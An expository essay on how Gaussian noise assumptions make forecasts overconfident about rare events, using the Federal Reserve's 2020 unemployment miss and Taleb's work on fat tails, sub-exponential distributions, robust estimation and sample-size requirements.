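# Overconfident forecasts from light-tailed noise assumptions, and Taleb's critique of financial risk models

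## Noise, tails and the two meanings of "sub-exponential"

A probabilistic forecast combines a best guess with an estimate of how far the outcome may stray from it. That estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The usual choice is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, under which very large errors are so improbable that a user can ignore them. If the real errors have heavier tails, so that large ones stay fairly probable, the forecast can match the record for years and then miss by a margin to which it had assigned almost no probability. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the best-known critic of this practice in finance, traded derivatives such as options for 21 years before becoming an author and professor of risk engineering. Since 2007 he has also advised Universa Investments, a tail-hedging fund that sells protection against market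 crashes and so gains when investors take the risk of a crash seriously, though the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb* describes his involvement as "totally passive" since January 2010.

### An unemployment forecast and its error band

In December 2019, the median projection among Federal Reserve policymakers was that US unemployment would be 3.5 percent in the fourth quarter of 2020. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2020) gave an error range of plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, or 2.7 to 4.3 percent. It put the probability of an outcome within such a range at about 70 percent, if uncertainty resembled that of the previous 20 years and the risks on either side were roughly equal. Unemployment was actually 6.7 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), so the projection missed by 3.2 points, four times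 that margin.

The 0.8 came from past forecast errors. Staff took winter projections by government and private forecasters for 1999 to 2018, squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root. If the errors average zero, this root mean squared error is also their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Getting from 0.8 to "70 percent" also requires the shape of the error distribution. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), who set out the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, state that future errors must be "stable, unbiased and normally distributed". A normal, or Gaussian, distribution has 68 percent of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, which they round to 70.

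Suppose we keep the standard deviation at 0.8 but change the shape of the noise distribution. Under Gaussian noise, the probability of an overshoot of four standard deviations or more is about 1 in 31,600. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, it is about 1 in 320. With the t distribution, 82 percent of outcomes also fall inside the band, so the band would look wider than necessary in ordinary years.

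Twenty years of unemployment forecast errors were compatible with two distribution shapes whose probabilities for an event like 2020 differ a hundredfold. Reifschneider and Tulip counted how many errors from 1996 to 2015 fell within one root mean squared error, and found between 73 and 85 percent, depending on the forecast horizon. Heavy tails would push that share above the 68 percent expected from a normal distribution. But the excess was not statistically significant, and they warn that their test probably had little power because the errors were few and many were correlated.

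However, the Federal Reserve published no probability for a miss of four error ranges, and the pandemic may have changed the distribution of errors instead of being a draw from the old one. The Federal Reserve also warned in the document that current conditions may differ from past ones, so policymakers add their own view of whether uncertainty is unusual. In December 2019 a substantial majority of them judged it broadly similar to the 20-year average. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) still derives symmetric intervals from 20 years of root mean squared errors.

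### Describing a distribution and its tail

Statisticians would call the gap between 3.5 and 6.7 percent noise, meaning the part of an outcome that the forecast does not explain and the forecaster treats as random. Noise in this sense can be large. An error band summarizes a forecast's predictive distribution, which is the full set of probabilities the forecast assigns to all possible outcomes. That distribution should account for uncertainty about the forecast's own parameters, such as whether 0.8 is the right standard deviation.

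A forecast is overconfident if outcomes fall outside its stated range more often than stated. Whether a forecast is overconfident therefore depends on which range one checks. In the example with three degrees of freedom, the Gaussian band is too wide at one standard deviation and far too narrow at four. Reifschneider and Tulip also mention psychological studies in which people, including experts, regularly give ranges that are too narrow. A wrong noise distribution can also make ranges too narrow, even if the forecaster has no such bias and applies the formula correctly.

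Statisticians use moments to describe how heavy a tail is. The moment of order p of a random quantity X is the average of X to the power p. The mean is the moment of order one, and the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the moment of order two after subtracting the mean. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. An observation ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 times as much to this average as an observation one standard deviation away, so kurtosis mostly reflects the extremes.

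Some of these averages are infinite. In a power law, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as x to the power −alpha, where alpha is the tail exponent and lower values mean heavier tails. The probability density falls as x to the power −(alpha + 1). The moment of order p is the integral of x to the power p times that density, which converges only if p is below alpha. With an alpha of 3, the variance is finite but the kurtosis is infinite. The kurtosis calculated from any actual sample is still a finite number, but it doesn't converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

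*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) tabulates how this affects the frequency of rare events. A Gaussian variable exceeds two standard deviations about once in 44 draws, four about once in 31,600, and eight about once in 1.6 million billion. A Student t variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds two, four and eight units of its own scale about once in 14, 71 and 491 draws. Each doubling of the deviation makes Gaussian exceedances rarer by a factor that itself grows rapidly. For the Student t, the factor rises towards a limit of 8, which is 2 to the power alpha.

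The table runs from the lightest tails to the heaviest. Its last column lists the positive values of r for which the average of exp(rX) is finite. This is a stricter requirement than a finite ordinary moment, because exp(rX) eventually grows faster than any power of X.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding a large x | Finite moments | Finite E[exp(rX)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, e.g. uniform | zero beyond a limit | all | every r |
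| Gaussian | falls roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²) | all | every r |
| Laplace (exponential tails, scale b) | falls as exp(−x/b) | all | r below 1/b |
| Lognormal | falls roughly as exp(−(ln x)²/2σ²) | all | none |
| Student t, alpha degrees of freedom | falls as x to the power −alpha | orders below alpha | none |
| Pareto, tail exponent alpha | falls as x to the power −alpha | orders below alpha | none |
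| Cauchy | falls as 1/x | none of order 1 or higher | none |

Among power laws, alpha determines how heavy the tail is, and the family hardly matters. A Student t and a Pareto with the same alpha have equally heavy tails, and the Cauchy is the Student t with one degree of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, is harder to place because all its moments are finite, yet its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Taleb remarks that it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution at low variance and like a very heavy-tailed one at high variance, so finding that data are lognormal is not necessarily reassuring.

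### One word for opposite things

The most important division here is between the Laplace and lognormal rows, and the standard term for it, "sub-exponential", has two contradictory meanings.

In concentration theory, the branch of probability that bounds how far sums and averages stray from their expected values, a variable is sub-exponential if its tails lie *below* an exponential curve. *High-dimensional probability and statistics* (Roch and Ma, 2021) states this as P(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−ct) for every t ≥ 0, where c is a positive constant that depends on the variable. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (Townes, 2025) gives an equivalent condition, that E[exp(rX)] is finite for all r in some interval around zero. Bounded, Gaussian and Laplace variables meet this definition, but the lognormal and distributions with heavier tails do not.

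In the mathematics of large insurance losses, "subexponential" refers to the *rate of decay*, which is slower than exponential. The definition compares a sum with its parts. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent positive losses with the same distribution. They belong to the subexponential class if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows without limit.

The 2 means that when two losses have a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. For large x, the chance that at least one of the two exceeds x is almost exactly twice the chance that a single loss does. If the sum exceeds x no more often than that, then one loss almost always exceeds x by itself when the sum does. The same holds for any fixed number of losses. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) credits Chistyakov with proving in 1964 that every distribution in this class is heavy-tailed.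 The class includes most of the heavy-tailed distributions used in practice. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, lists the regularly varying distributions (essentially power laws), the lognormal, and the Weibull, which is heavy-tailed when its shape parameter is below one.

A positive variable that is sub-exponential in concentration theory cannot belong to the subexponential class used in insurance mathematics. Townes writes in the first tradition, in a machine learning journal, and Taleb writes in the second. The terms "light-tailed" and "heavy-tailed" avoid the confusion. Light tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential, which is what concentration theorists mean by "sub-exponential", and heavy tails shrink more slowly than every exponential. "Subexponential class" can then keep its insurance meaning. Taleb avoids "heavy-tailed" and reserves "fat-tailed"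 for extremely heavy tails, especially power laws.

The formal test for the border is the Cramér condition, after the Swedish mathematician and actuary Harald Cramér. A loss X satisfies it if E[exp(rX)] is finite for *some* r above 0. One line shows why this forces a light tail. X exceeds t exactly when exp(rX) exceeds exp(rt), and a positive quantity with average A exceeds a level L with probability at most A/L, so

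P(X > t) ≤ E[exp(rX)] · exp(−rt).

The tail therefore lies under an exponential curve if E[exp(rX)] is finite for even one positive r. A footnote in Taleb's monograph states the condition "for all r > 0", which is too strong. For an exponential variable with mean 1, E[exp(rX)] equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. Taleb's wording would exclude the exponential and Laplace distributions from the light-tailed class. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives the usual definition, under which X is heavy-tailed if E[exp(rX)] is infinite for all positive r, and light-tailed otherwise. The error does little harm to Taleb's argument, because his main text correctly states that subexponential distributions have no finite exponential moments.

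### Height, wealth and the single large term

Taleb explains the difference with two people picked at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable combination is two people of 2.05 metres each, not one of 4 metres and one of 10 centimetres. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most probable split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000, not $18 million each.

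For two independent Gaussian deviations a and b, the joint density is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2σ²). If the sum a + b is fixed, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal, so the even split has the highest density. For two power-law quantities, the joint density is proportional to the product ab raised to the power −(alpha + 1), so it is highest where ab is smallest, with nearly everything on one side. In the wealth example, the product is 9,000 times smaller for Taleb's lopsided split than for the even one. The exponential distribution marks the border between these cases because its joint density depends only on the sum, which makes every split equally probable.

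One can make the same comparison with tail probabilities. Taleb calculates that two independent Gaussian variables both exceed three standard deviations about 1.8 times in a million, while one variable exceeds six about once in a billion, so the pair is some 1,800 times as likely. He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a strict comparison would pair the single large deviation with an ordinary one, but says that the conclusion would not change. His table implies the reverse for the Student t with three degrees of freedom, where a single deviation beyond 20 units of scale is about 120 times as likely as a pair beyond 10.

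Taleb calls the two worlds Mediocristan, where no single observation can much change the properties of a large sample, and Extremistan, where rare events play a disproportionate part in determining them. He draws the boundary at the subexponential class. Averages also converge far more slowly in Extremistan, which matters when estimating risk from a historical record.

Taleb notes that a distribution can lack every exponential moment and still fall outside the subexponential class. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* reports that mathematicians have not agreed on an exact definition of the single-large-term principle, and *A new class of large claim size distributions* (2013) proposes a definition that includes even some light-tailed distributions. Among the distributions in the table, however, the heavy-tailed ones are those whose extreme sums come from one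 large term.

The distinction matters most directly to insurers, because pooling protects them only if ruin would take many bad claims at once. Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped insurance contract where catastrophe is possible. This is sensible advice about caps, but heavy tails do not make the probability of ruin impossible to calculate. According to *A new class of large claim size distributions*, membership of the subexponential class allows an elegant description of that probability in the Cramér–Lundberg model, the standard model of an insurer with steady premium income and random claims.

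Taleb also applies the distinction to US jobless claims. He plots the data and finds that the jump in March 2020 hardly changes the estimated tail exponent, and he argues that the earlier data already showed a power law. In his view, an economist who called the jump an outlier was using the wrong distribution. The plot does not establish which noise distribution the Federal Reserve should have assumed, because new claims for benefits are a different series from errors in forecasts of the unemployment rate. But it weakens the excuse that nothing in past labour market data suggested such a jump was possible.

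## How light-tailed noise makes a forecast too sure

Forecasters in many fields combine the spread of past errors with an assumed shape for the error distribution, as the Federal Reserve does. They can then calculate the probability of an error of any size, including sizes nobody has yet seen.

Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 independent past errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 and none beyond 10 in either direction. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, this record is compatible with any probability up to about 0.3 percent that the next error will be beyond 10. The Gaussian formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻²³. That calculation uses only the standard deviation from the record, so the difference of twenty orders of magnitude comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. If the errors actually follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard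 deviation, about two in three records of this length will contain no error beyond 10, and the chance that the next error is beyond 10 will still be 1 in 2,400.

### Three distributions with the same spread

The table below gives the probability of a miss of more than k standard deviations in either direction. For the Laplace distribution this is exp(−1.414k), and for the Student t with three degrees of freedom it is (2/π)[arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)]. All three distributions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so a forecaster who knows only those two numbers cannot tell them apart. (Taleb's figures for the Student t use units of its own scale, and 1.73 of those make one standard deviation.)

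| Miss beyond k standard deviations | Gaussian | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| k = 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| k = 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| k = 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 95 percent range, which forecasters check most often, looks about right even when the noise has heavier tails than the forecast assumes. A Gaussian 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast, and it contains 95.7 percent of outcomes if the noise is really Student t. A forecaster would need about 3,500 independent forecasts for that discrepancy to reach two standard errors, and even then it would suggest that the range was slightly too wide.

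The choice of noise distribution matters greatly for large misses. For a quantity forecast every trading day, a five-sigma miss (more than five standard deviations) is expected about once every 309 trading days under the Student t and about once every 6,900 years under the Gaussian.

A forecaster can detect fairly quickly that the Gaussian is wrong by counting misses larger than three standard deviations, since 1,000 errors should include about three under the Gaussian and 14 under either the Laplace or the Student t. The forecaster might then switch to the Laplace, which has the right frequency at three standard deviations. But if the noise is really Student t, the Laplace still understates the chance of a ten-sigma miss nearly 600-fold. Replacing one light tail with another moves the model's error further into the tail, where fewer observations can reveal it. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On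 the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, found that popular methods have surprising difficulty distinguishing exponential from power-type tails, and that a clear answer takes particularly large samples. For market returns, *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* reports a similar difficulty separating power laws from stretched exponentials, whose tails can also be heavy but eventually fall faster than any power law.

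These differences matter when someone has to explain a loss. By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27 percent since the start of the year, and the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that under a Gaussian distribution a single loss of that size would be expected once every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. In a footnote, they reject the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference. That is true for Laplace losses, where the expected wait is still about 18 trillion years, but not for Student t losses, where it is about 295 years. Even the Student t can't easily explain "several days in a row", because two such losses on consecutive days would occur about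 once in 22 million years if the days were independent. The spread of losses had probably risen, and Goldman was probably measuring its losses against an outdated standard deviation.

Another response is to keep the bell curve and make it wider. The LessWrong post *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty* recommends widening the range rather than adjusting the probability. Its first example is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.61 percent, apparently a 20-sigma event. The post puts the Gaussian probability at around 10⁻⁵⁰, but *Table of normal tail probabilities*, which was compiled to make readers sceptical of "25 sigma events", gives the correct value as 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Multiplying such a small probability by any reasonable factor still leaves it implausibly small, whereas multiplying the standard deviation by five makes the crash a four-sigma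 day, which should occur about once in 60 years. However, the wider curve also implies a 69 percent chance, every day, of a move beyond two of the old standard deviations. The distributions in the table put that chance at 4 to 6 percent. One commenter on the post made essentially this objection, that a wider bell curve cannot fit data that do not follow a bell curve.

A ten-sigma miss is also strong evidence against the Gaussian model. Someone who gave the Student t one chance in a million before the miss, and the Gaussian the rest, should favour the Student t by about 27 trillion to one after it. Taleb applies this argument to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He recalls that at least two of its partners described its losses as a ten-sigma event.

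The same reasoning applies before any miss has happened. A forecaster who is 99 percent sure of the Gaussian and gives the Student t the other 1 percent should put the chance of a ten-sigma miss at about 4 in a million, nearly all of which comes from the 1 percent. A forecaster who believes the Gaussian figure of 1.5 × 10⁻²³ must put the chance that the Student t is right below about 1 in 10¹⁹, and I know of no forecasting record that could justify that.

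### What light tails buy

Light tails are popular partly because they come with strong guarantees about averages. Lim (2020), in *A Short Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*, derives these guarantees with the same exponential argument that shows why the Cramér condition forces a light tail. For a sum S of n independent errors with mean zero, and any positive r,

P(S ≥ s) ≤ exp(−rs) · E[exp(rS)].

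Because the errors are independent, E[exp(rS)] is a product of n factors, one per error. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its factor is at most exp(r²σ²/2) for every r, and a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ has a factor exactly equal to this bound. If every error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, exp(−rs)E[exp(rS)] is at most exp(−rs + nr²σ²/2), which is smallest at r = s/(nσ²). Setting s to kσ√n and counting misses in both directions gives Hoeffding's inequality, that the average of n errors differs from its expected value by k standard errors or more with probability at most 2 exp(−k²/2), where one standard error is σ/√n.

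For Laplace errors, E[exp(rX)] is finite only when r is small, so the best r may be too large to use. In such cases, Roch and Li (2021), in *Lecture 7*, use the largest permitted r to prove Bernstein's inequality. Roch and Johnson (2021) point out in *Lecture 8* that the bound falls like a Gaussian tail for small deviations of the sum and like an exponential for large ones. The Gaussian-like range widens as n grows.

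If the forecaster knows only that the variance is finite, there may be no usable r, but the same argument can still be applied to squares. The squared deviation has an average of σ², so it reaches k²σ² with probability at most 1/k², which is Chebyshev's inequality. The next table compares the guarantees of the three inequalities for an average of 100 errors. It uses Lim's version of Bernstein's inequality because its constants are explicit.

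| Average off by at least k standard errors | Hoeffding, Gaussian errors | Bernstein, Laplace errors | Chebyshev, any finite variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | at most 2.2% | at most 4.9% | at most 11% |
| k = 5 | at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | at most 4% |
| k = 10 | at most 3.9 × 10⁻²² | at most 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ | at most 1% |

Chebyshev's figures are worst cases, and for most distributions large errors are much less likely. An average of 100 Student t errors with three degrees of freedom is off by more than ten standard errors about 4 times in 100,000, nearly always because one error is enormous. That rate is well below Chebyshev's 1 percent but 17 orders of magnitude above the Gaussian guarantee.

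The assumption of light tails matters more when the forecaster wants to be more certain. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) gives the sub-Gaussian guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean is within σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) of the truth. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes only a finite variance, gives a margin of σ/√(nδ). At 95 percent confidence these margins are 2.7 and 4.5 standard errors, which is a tolerable difference. If the forecaster will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the margins are 5.4 and 1,000 standard errors, and shrinking the second to match the first would take about 34,000 times as many observations. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) therefore asks whether any method can achieve the sub-Gaussian rate when the data have only a bounded variance.

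Some methods can estimate a mean reliably from heavy-tailed data, although the sample mean is not one of them. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) calls the existence of such methods perhaps surprising. One example is the median of means, which splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. One huge error can then distort only one block's average. This protects the forecaster's best guess, but it doesn't make the next outcome any more likely to land near that guess, because that outcome has its own noise.

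### When the evidence conflicts

The assumed tail also determines what a forecaster concludes from surprising data. Suppose the forecaster's belief about an unknown quantity θ, before seeing any data, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, or N(0, 1) for short. This is the prior. An instrument whose noise is also N(0, 1) then gives a reading of 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the density of the reading, so the updated belief, or posterior, is proportional to

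exp(−θ²/2) · exp(−(10 − θ)²/2).

Completing the square shows that this is N(5, 0.5). The forecaster is now more confident than before, but in a value that neither source supports. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71, so the prior mean and the reading each lie about seven standard deviations from the posterior mean. A reading of 0, which matches the prior mean, would have produced the same variance, because the stated confidence in a Gaussian model with known variances depends on how much evidence there is, not on whether the evidence agrees. The model gave a reading this far from zero a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion, but the update doesn't use that probability.

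With Student t noise of the same variance and three degrees of freedom, the second factor becomes (1 + (10 − θ)²)⁻². The posterior mean is then 0.42, with a standard deviation of 1.02, so the forecaster largely ignores the reading. A reading of 100 would move the mean to only 0.04, compared with 50 under Gaussian noise. Under Laplace noise, a reading of 10 moves the mean to 1.41, and a reading of 100 moves it no further. As a reading gets further from the prior mean, its effect on the forecast grows without limit under Gaussian noise, levels off under Laplace noise, and eventually shrinks toward zero under Student t noise.

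Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with a first analysis by Dennis Lindley in 1968 and a formal theory by Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan in the 1970s. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) explains the result using O'Hagan's concept of credence, a measure of the information in a tail. If all observations have the same heavy-tailed distribution, several observations that agree have more credence together than a lone outlier, so the posterior stays near them.

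When the two sources conflict, the posterior discounts the one with the heavier tail. A Student t prior with Gaussian noise gives a posterior mean of 9.58, the mirror image of the earlier result. If both are Student t, the posterior has two peaks, near 0 and near 10, and its density at 5 is about a forty-fifth of its density at either source. The mean is still 5, but the full distribution now shows the conflict.

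Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, observe that prior information may be substantial about location and scale but is very weak about the tails, which are crucial when the prior and the sample conflict. They call the usual light-tailed priors "dogmatic" and recommend heavy-tailed ones, under which Bayes' theorem automatically discards irrelevant prior information. I find this a persuasive argument against using a Gaussian by default.

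 But it also means that the outcome of a conflict rests on the part of the model about which the modeller knows least.

Assuming heavy-tailed noise has a drawback too, because the surprising reading may be correct. In the example with Student t noise, five independent readings of 10 bring the posterior mean only to about 2.9, whereas Gaussian noise would have brought it to 8.3. After a sixth, about 86 percent of the posterior probability lies above 7.5. The forecaster resists a real change for a while and then accepts it abruptly.

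O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of proofs that heavy-tailed models wholly or partly reject one of the conflicting sources of information as the conflict becomes extreme. They warn that these results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use.

### Least squares and a single outlier

The theory has since advanced for models such as linear regression. Forecasters usually fit a regression line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Under Gaussian noise, this is also the maximum likelihood line, the one that makes the observed data most probable. The density of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). If the errors are independent, the density of the whole sample is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is a constant minus the sum of e²/2σ².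 Maximizing the likelihood therefore means minimizing the sum of squares.

Squaring the errors gives points far from the line a lot of influence, because each point pulls on the line in proportion to its error. Suppose eleven points lie exactly on the line y = x, with x running from 0 to 10, and the last y is changed from 10 to 32. The least-squares slope doubles from 1 to 2, and the new line, y = 2x − 3, misses the changed point and nine of the other ten. Under Laplace noise, maximum likelihood minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead, and the line in this example stays at y = x however high the last point goes. Under Student t noise with three degrees of freedom and known spread, a point's pull is strongest when its error is one standard deviation and weakens as the error grows beyond that.

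The tilted line is the regression version of the N(5, 0.5) posterior. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) calls it an undesirable compromise, in which the posterior concentrates on an area that no source of information supports. The paper proves that, for a line through the origin and noise with tails heavier than any power law, the posterior converges to the one from the non-outliers alone as the outliers move towards infinity. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives a shorter proof for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors and identifies which steps would need to change for other models.

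Taleb distrusts robust statistics because he thinks a measure that barely responds to an extreme event may be uninformative. This is a fair criticism of anyone who deletes an outlier and then publishes a Gaussian error band around the line fitted to the remaining data. If the analyst instead fits a Student t model and estimates its degrees of freedom, the outlier has little effect on the slope but counts as evidence that the noise is heavy-tailed, which raises the stated probability of another outlier.

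Taleb also overstates the case when he writes that least squares fails under thick tails because the Gauss–Markov theorem requires thin ones. The theorem requires errors that have mean zero and equal, finite variances and are uncorrelated with one another. Student t noise with three degrees of freedom has thick tails and meets these conditions. When they hold, least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator, meaning one that is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes and is right on average. Taleb allows for this reading in the same passage, but adds that real samples may be too small for the theorem to be of much use.

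A better argument against relying on the theorem is that even the best linear estimator can be poor. When the noise follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, least squares needs about twice as many observations as maximum likelihood under the correct model to reach the same precision in a large sample. With 2.1 degrees of freedom, the variance is still finite and the theorem still holds, but least squares needs about 13 times as many.

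### Where a Gaussian model is good enough

A defender of the Gaussian could reply that every model is an approximation and that this one fails only where events are rare, which is a sufficient answer for many questions. A shop deciding how much stock to hold for an ordinary week, or a forecaster publishing a 90 or 95 percent range, loses little by assuming Gaussian noise. The same is true of any decision where the harm from a miss stops growing after two or three standard deviations. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes this case for the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, which assumes Gaussian changes in the logarithm of the underlying asset's price. The commenter argues that the price of an option with less than a year to run depends more on moves within two standard deviations than on outliers.

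The central limit theorem offers a more ambitious defence of assuming Gaussian noise, but one that is nearly useless for rare events. It implies that an error should be close to Gaussian if it is the sum of many small independent influences, whatever the distribution of each. But the theorem controls only the absolute error in a probability. The Berry–Esseen theorem, in the form that Lim gives, bounds that error by 0.4748 · E|X|³/(σ³√n) for a sum of n terms. For 10,000 Laplace terms, the bound is one percentage point, which is good enough for a 95 percent range but too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. For Student t terms with three degrees of freedom, E|X|³ is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

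More data doesn't fix the error band either. As a sample grows, the uncertainty about a regression line shrinks and usually becomes approximately Gaussian. But a forecast of the next outcome also has to include the noise in that outcome, and the tail of that noise doesn't depend on the sample size.

The approximation is therefore unsafe when the answer depends on errors larger than any in the record, as when an insurer sets reserves against ruin, and when the forecaster has to decide how much to trust a surprising observation. It can also distort quantities that seem unrelated to the tail. Under Student t noise with three degrees of freedom, errors beyond five standard deviations occur about once in 309 and account for a quarter of the variance, compared with about 0.0015 percent of the variance under the Gaussian. A year of 250 daily errors has a 44 percent chance of containing none that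 large, and in those years the measured variance is on average about 25 percent too low. The forecaster then also underestimates the standard deviation, which is the only number the routine estimates from the data.

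## How much data heavy tails demand

A year without a large error makes the measured variance too low, and missing extremes can distort the average of heavy-tailed data in the same way. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations converges to the true mean if that mean is finite, even if the variance is infinite. But the law doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and with heavy tails it can take impractically long.

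### When rare observations carry the mean

In a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent (alpha) of 1.16, the largest 20 percent of observations account for 80 percent of the total, the familiar "80/20" case. If the minimum is 1, the mean is alpha/(alpha − 1), or 7.25. The probability that an observation exceeds the mean is 7.25 to the power −1.16, so about 90 percent of observations fall below it. The largest one in a hundred contribute 53 percent of the mean, and the largest one in a million still contribute 15 percent, but a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no observations that large.

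A typical sample therefore understates the mean. In half of all samples of 1,000, the largest observation is below about 530. A sample whose largest observation is exactly that size has an expected average of 5.1, 29 percent too low. The same calculation for a million observations gives 6.4, still 11 percent too low. Averaged over all possible samples, the sample mean is still correct, because a few samples contain an enormous observation and greatly overstate the mean.

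When alpha is between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average of n observations shrinks as n to the power −(1 − 1/alpha), compared with n to the power −1/2 for Gaussian data. Halving the error takes about 150 times as many observations in the 80/20 case, compared with four times as many for Gaussian data.

### Kappa and the equivalent sample size

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need*, proposed a measure of this slowness that applies to samples of realistic size. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent terms, meaning the average distance between the sum and its expected value. Kappa is the number that satisfies

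M(n)/M(n₀) = (n/n₀)^(1/(2 − kappa)).

For Gaussian terms, M(n), the deviation of the sum, grows as the square root of n, so kappa is 0. If M(n) grows in proportion to n, averaging does not reduce the deviation, and kappa is 1. Taleb assigns a kappa of 1 to the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean.

Kappa can be turned into a sample size. The average is the sum divided by n, so its typical error is M(n)/n. Starting from a single observation, that error is M(1) times n^(−(1 − kappa)/(2 − kappa)). Suppose we want the same error as the average of 30 Gaussian observations with the same M(1). Setting n^(−(1 − kappa)/(2 − kappa)) equal to 30^(−1/2) gives

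n = 30^((2 − kappa)/(2(1 − kappa))).

Taleb's paper instead has n = 30^(1/(1 − kappa)), which doesn't follow from the definition and is too large whenever kappa is between 0 and 1. The table compares the two formulas. Its kappa values for alpha = 3 come from sums of two terms, and its value for the 80/20 case is 2 − alpha, the limit for long sums.

| Distribution | Kappa | Taleb's formula | Equating the errors |
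|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Student t, alpha = 3 | 0.29 | 120 | 60 |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 0.46 | 543 | about 130 |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.7 billion | about 230,000 |

Even the corrected figures for alpha = 3 are too high, because kappa falls as terms are added. Taleb's exact expression for M(n) in the Student t case gives 44 observations. Interpolating between his values of kappa for sums of 30 and 100 terms gives about 60 for the Pareto. In the 80/20 case the figure is too low, and the limiting distribution of such sums gives about 370,000.

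Another table in Taleb's monograph puts the requirement for the 80/20 case at 10¹¹ or more. Its entries follow the exponent derived here, but they are larger because the table compares distributions with the same scale parameter rather than the same M(1), so a single heavy-tailed observation already has a larger typical error than a Gaussian one.

Taleb's general point still holds after the correction when the variance is infinite, because most fields cannot collect the hundreds of thousands of observations needed to match 30 Gaussian ones. When alpha is 3, matching the Gaussian takes one and a half to two times as much data, much less than the "4 times as much" he reports for the Student t. However, M(n) measures only the typical error of an average, and very large errors remain far more common than under the Gaussian.

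Kappa also doesn't directly measure how heavy a tail is. For both the Laplace distribution and the Student t with three degrees of freedom, M(2) is exactly 1.5 times M(1), which gives both a kappa of 0.29 for two terms, although the Laplace is light-tailed and the Student t has a power-law tail. For this Student t, kappa declines in proportion to 1/log(n), which Taleb calls "excruciatingly slow". But much of that slowness comes from measuring kappa from a single term. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 Student t observations almost exactly halves the typical error, as it would for Gaussian data.

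The same arithmetic applies to diversification, because adding an independent security to a portfolio stabilizes it much as another observation stabilizes an average. Taleb puts the kappa of single stocks between 0.3 and 0.7. At a kappa of 0.5, matching the stability of 30 Gaussian securities would take about 160 stocks, or 900 by his formula. Real stocks move together, so even 160 is too low an estimate.

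### Two ways to look past the sample

Analysts can use a maximum-to-sum plot to check whether a moment might be infinite. For each sample size n, they raise the absolute values of the first n observations to the power p, then divide the largest result by the sum of all n. If the moment of order p is finite, this ratio converges to zero as n grows. If the ratio stays large or keeps jumping back up, a single observation still makes up much of the sum, and the moment may be infinite. Taleb uses the fourth-power version to argue that nobody can reliably measure the kurtosis of market returns.

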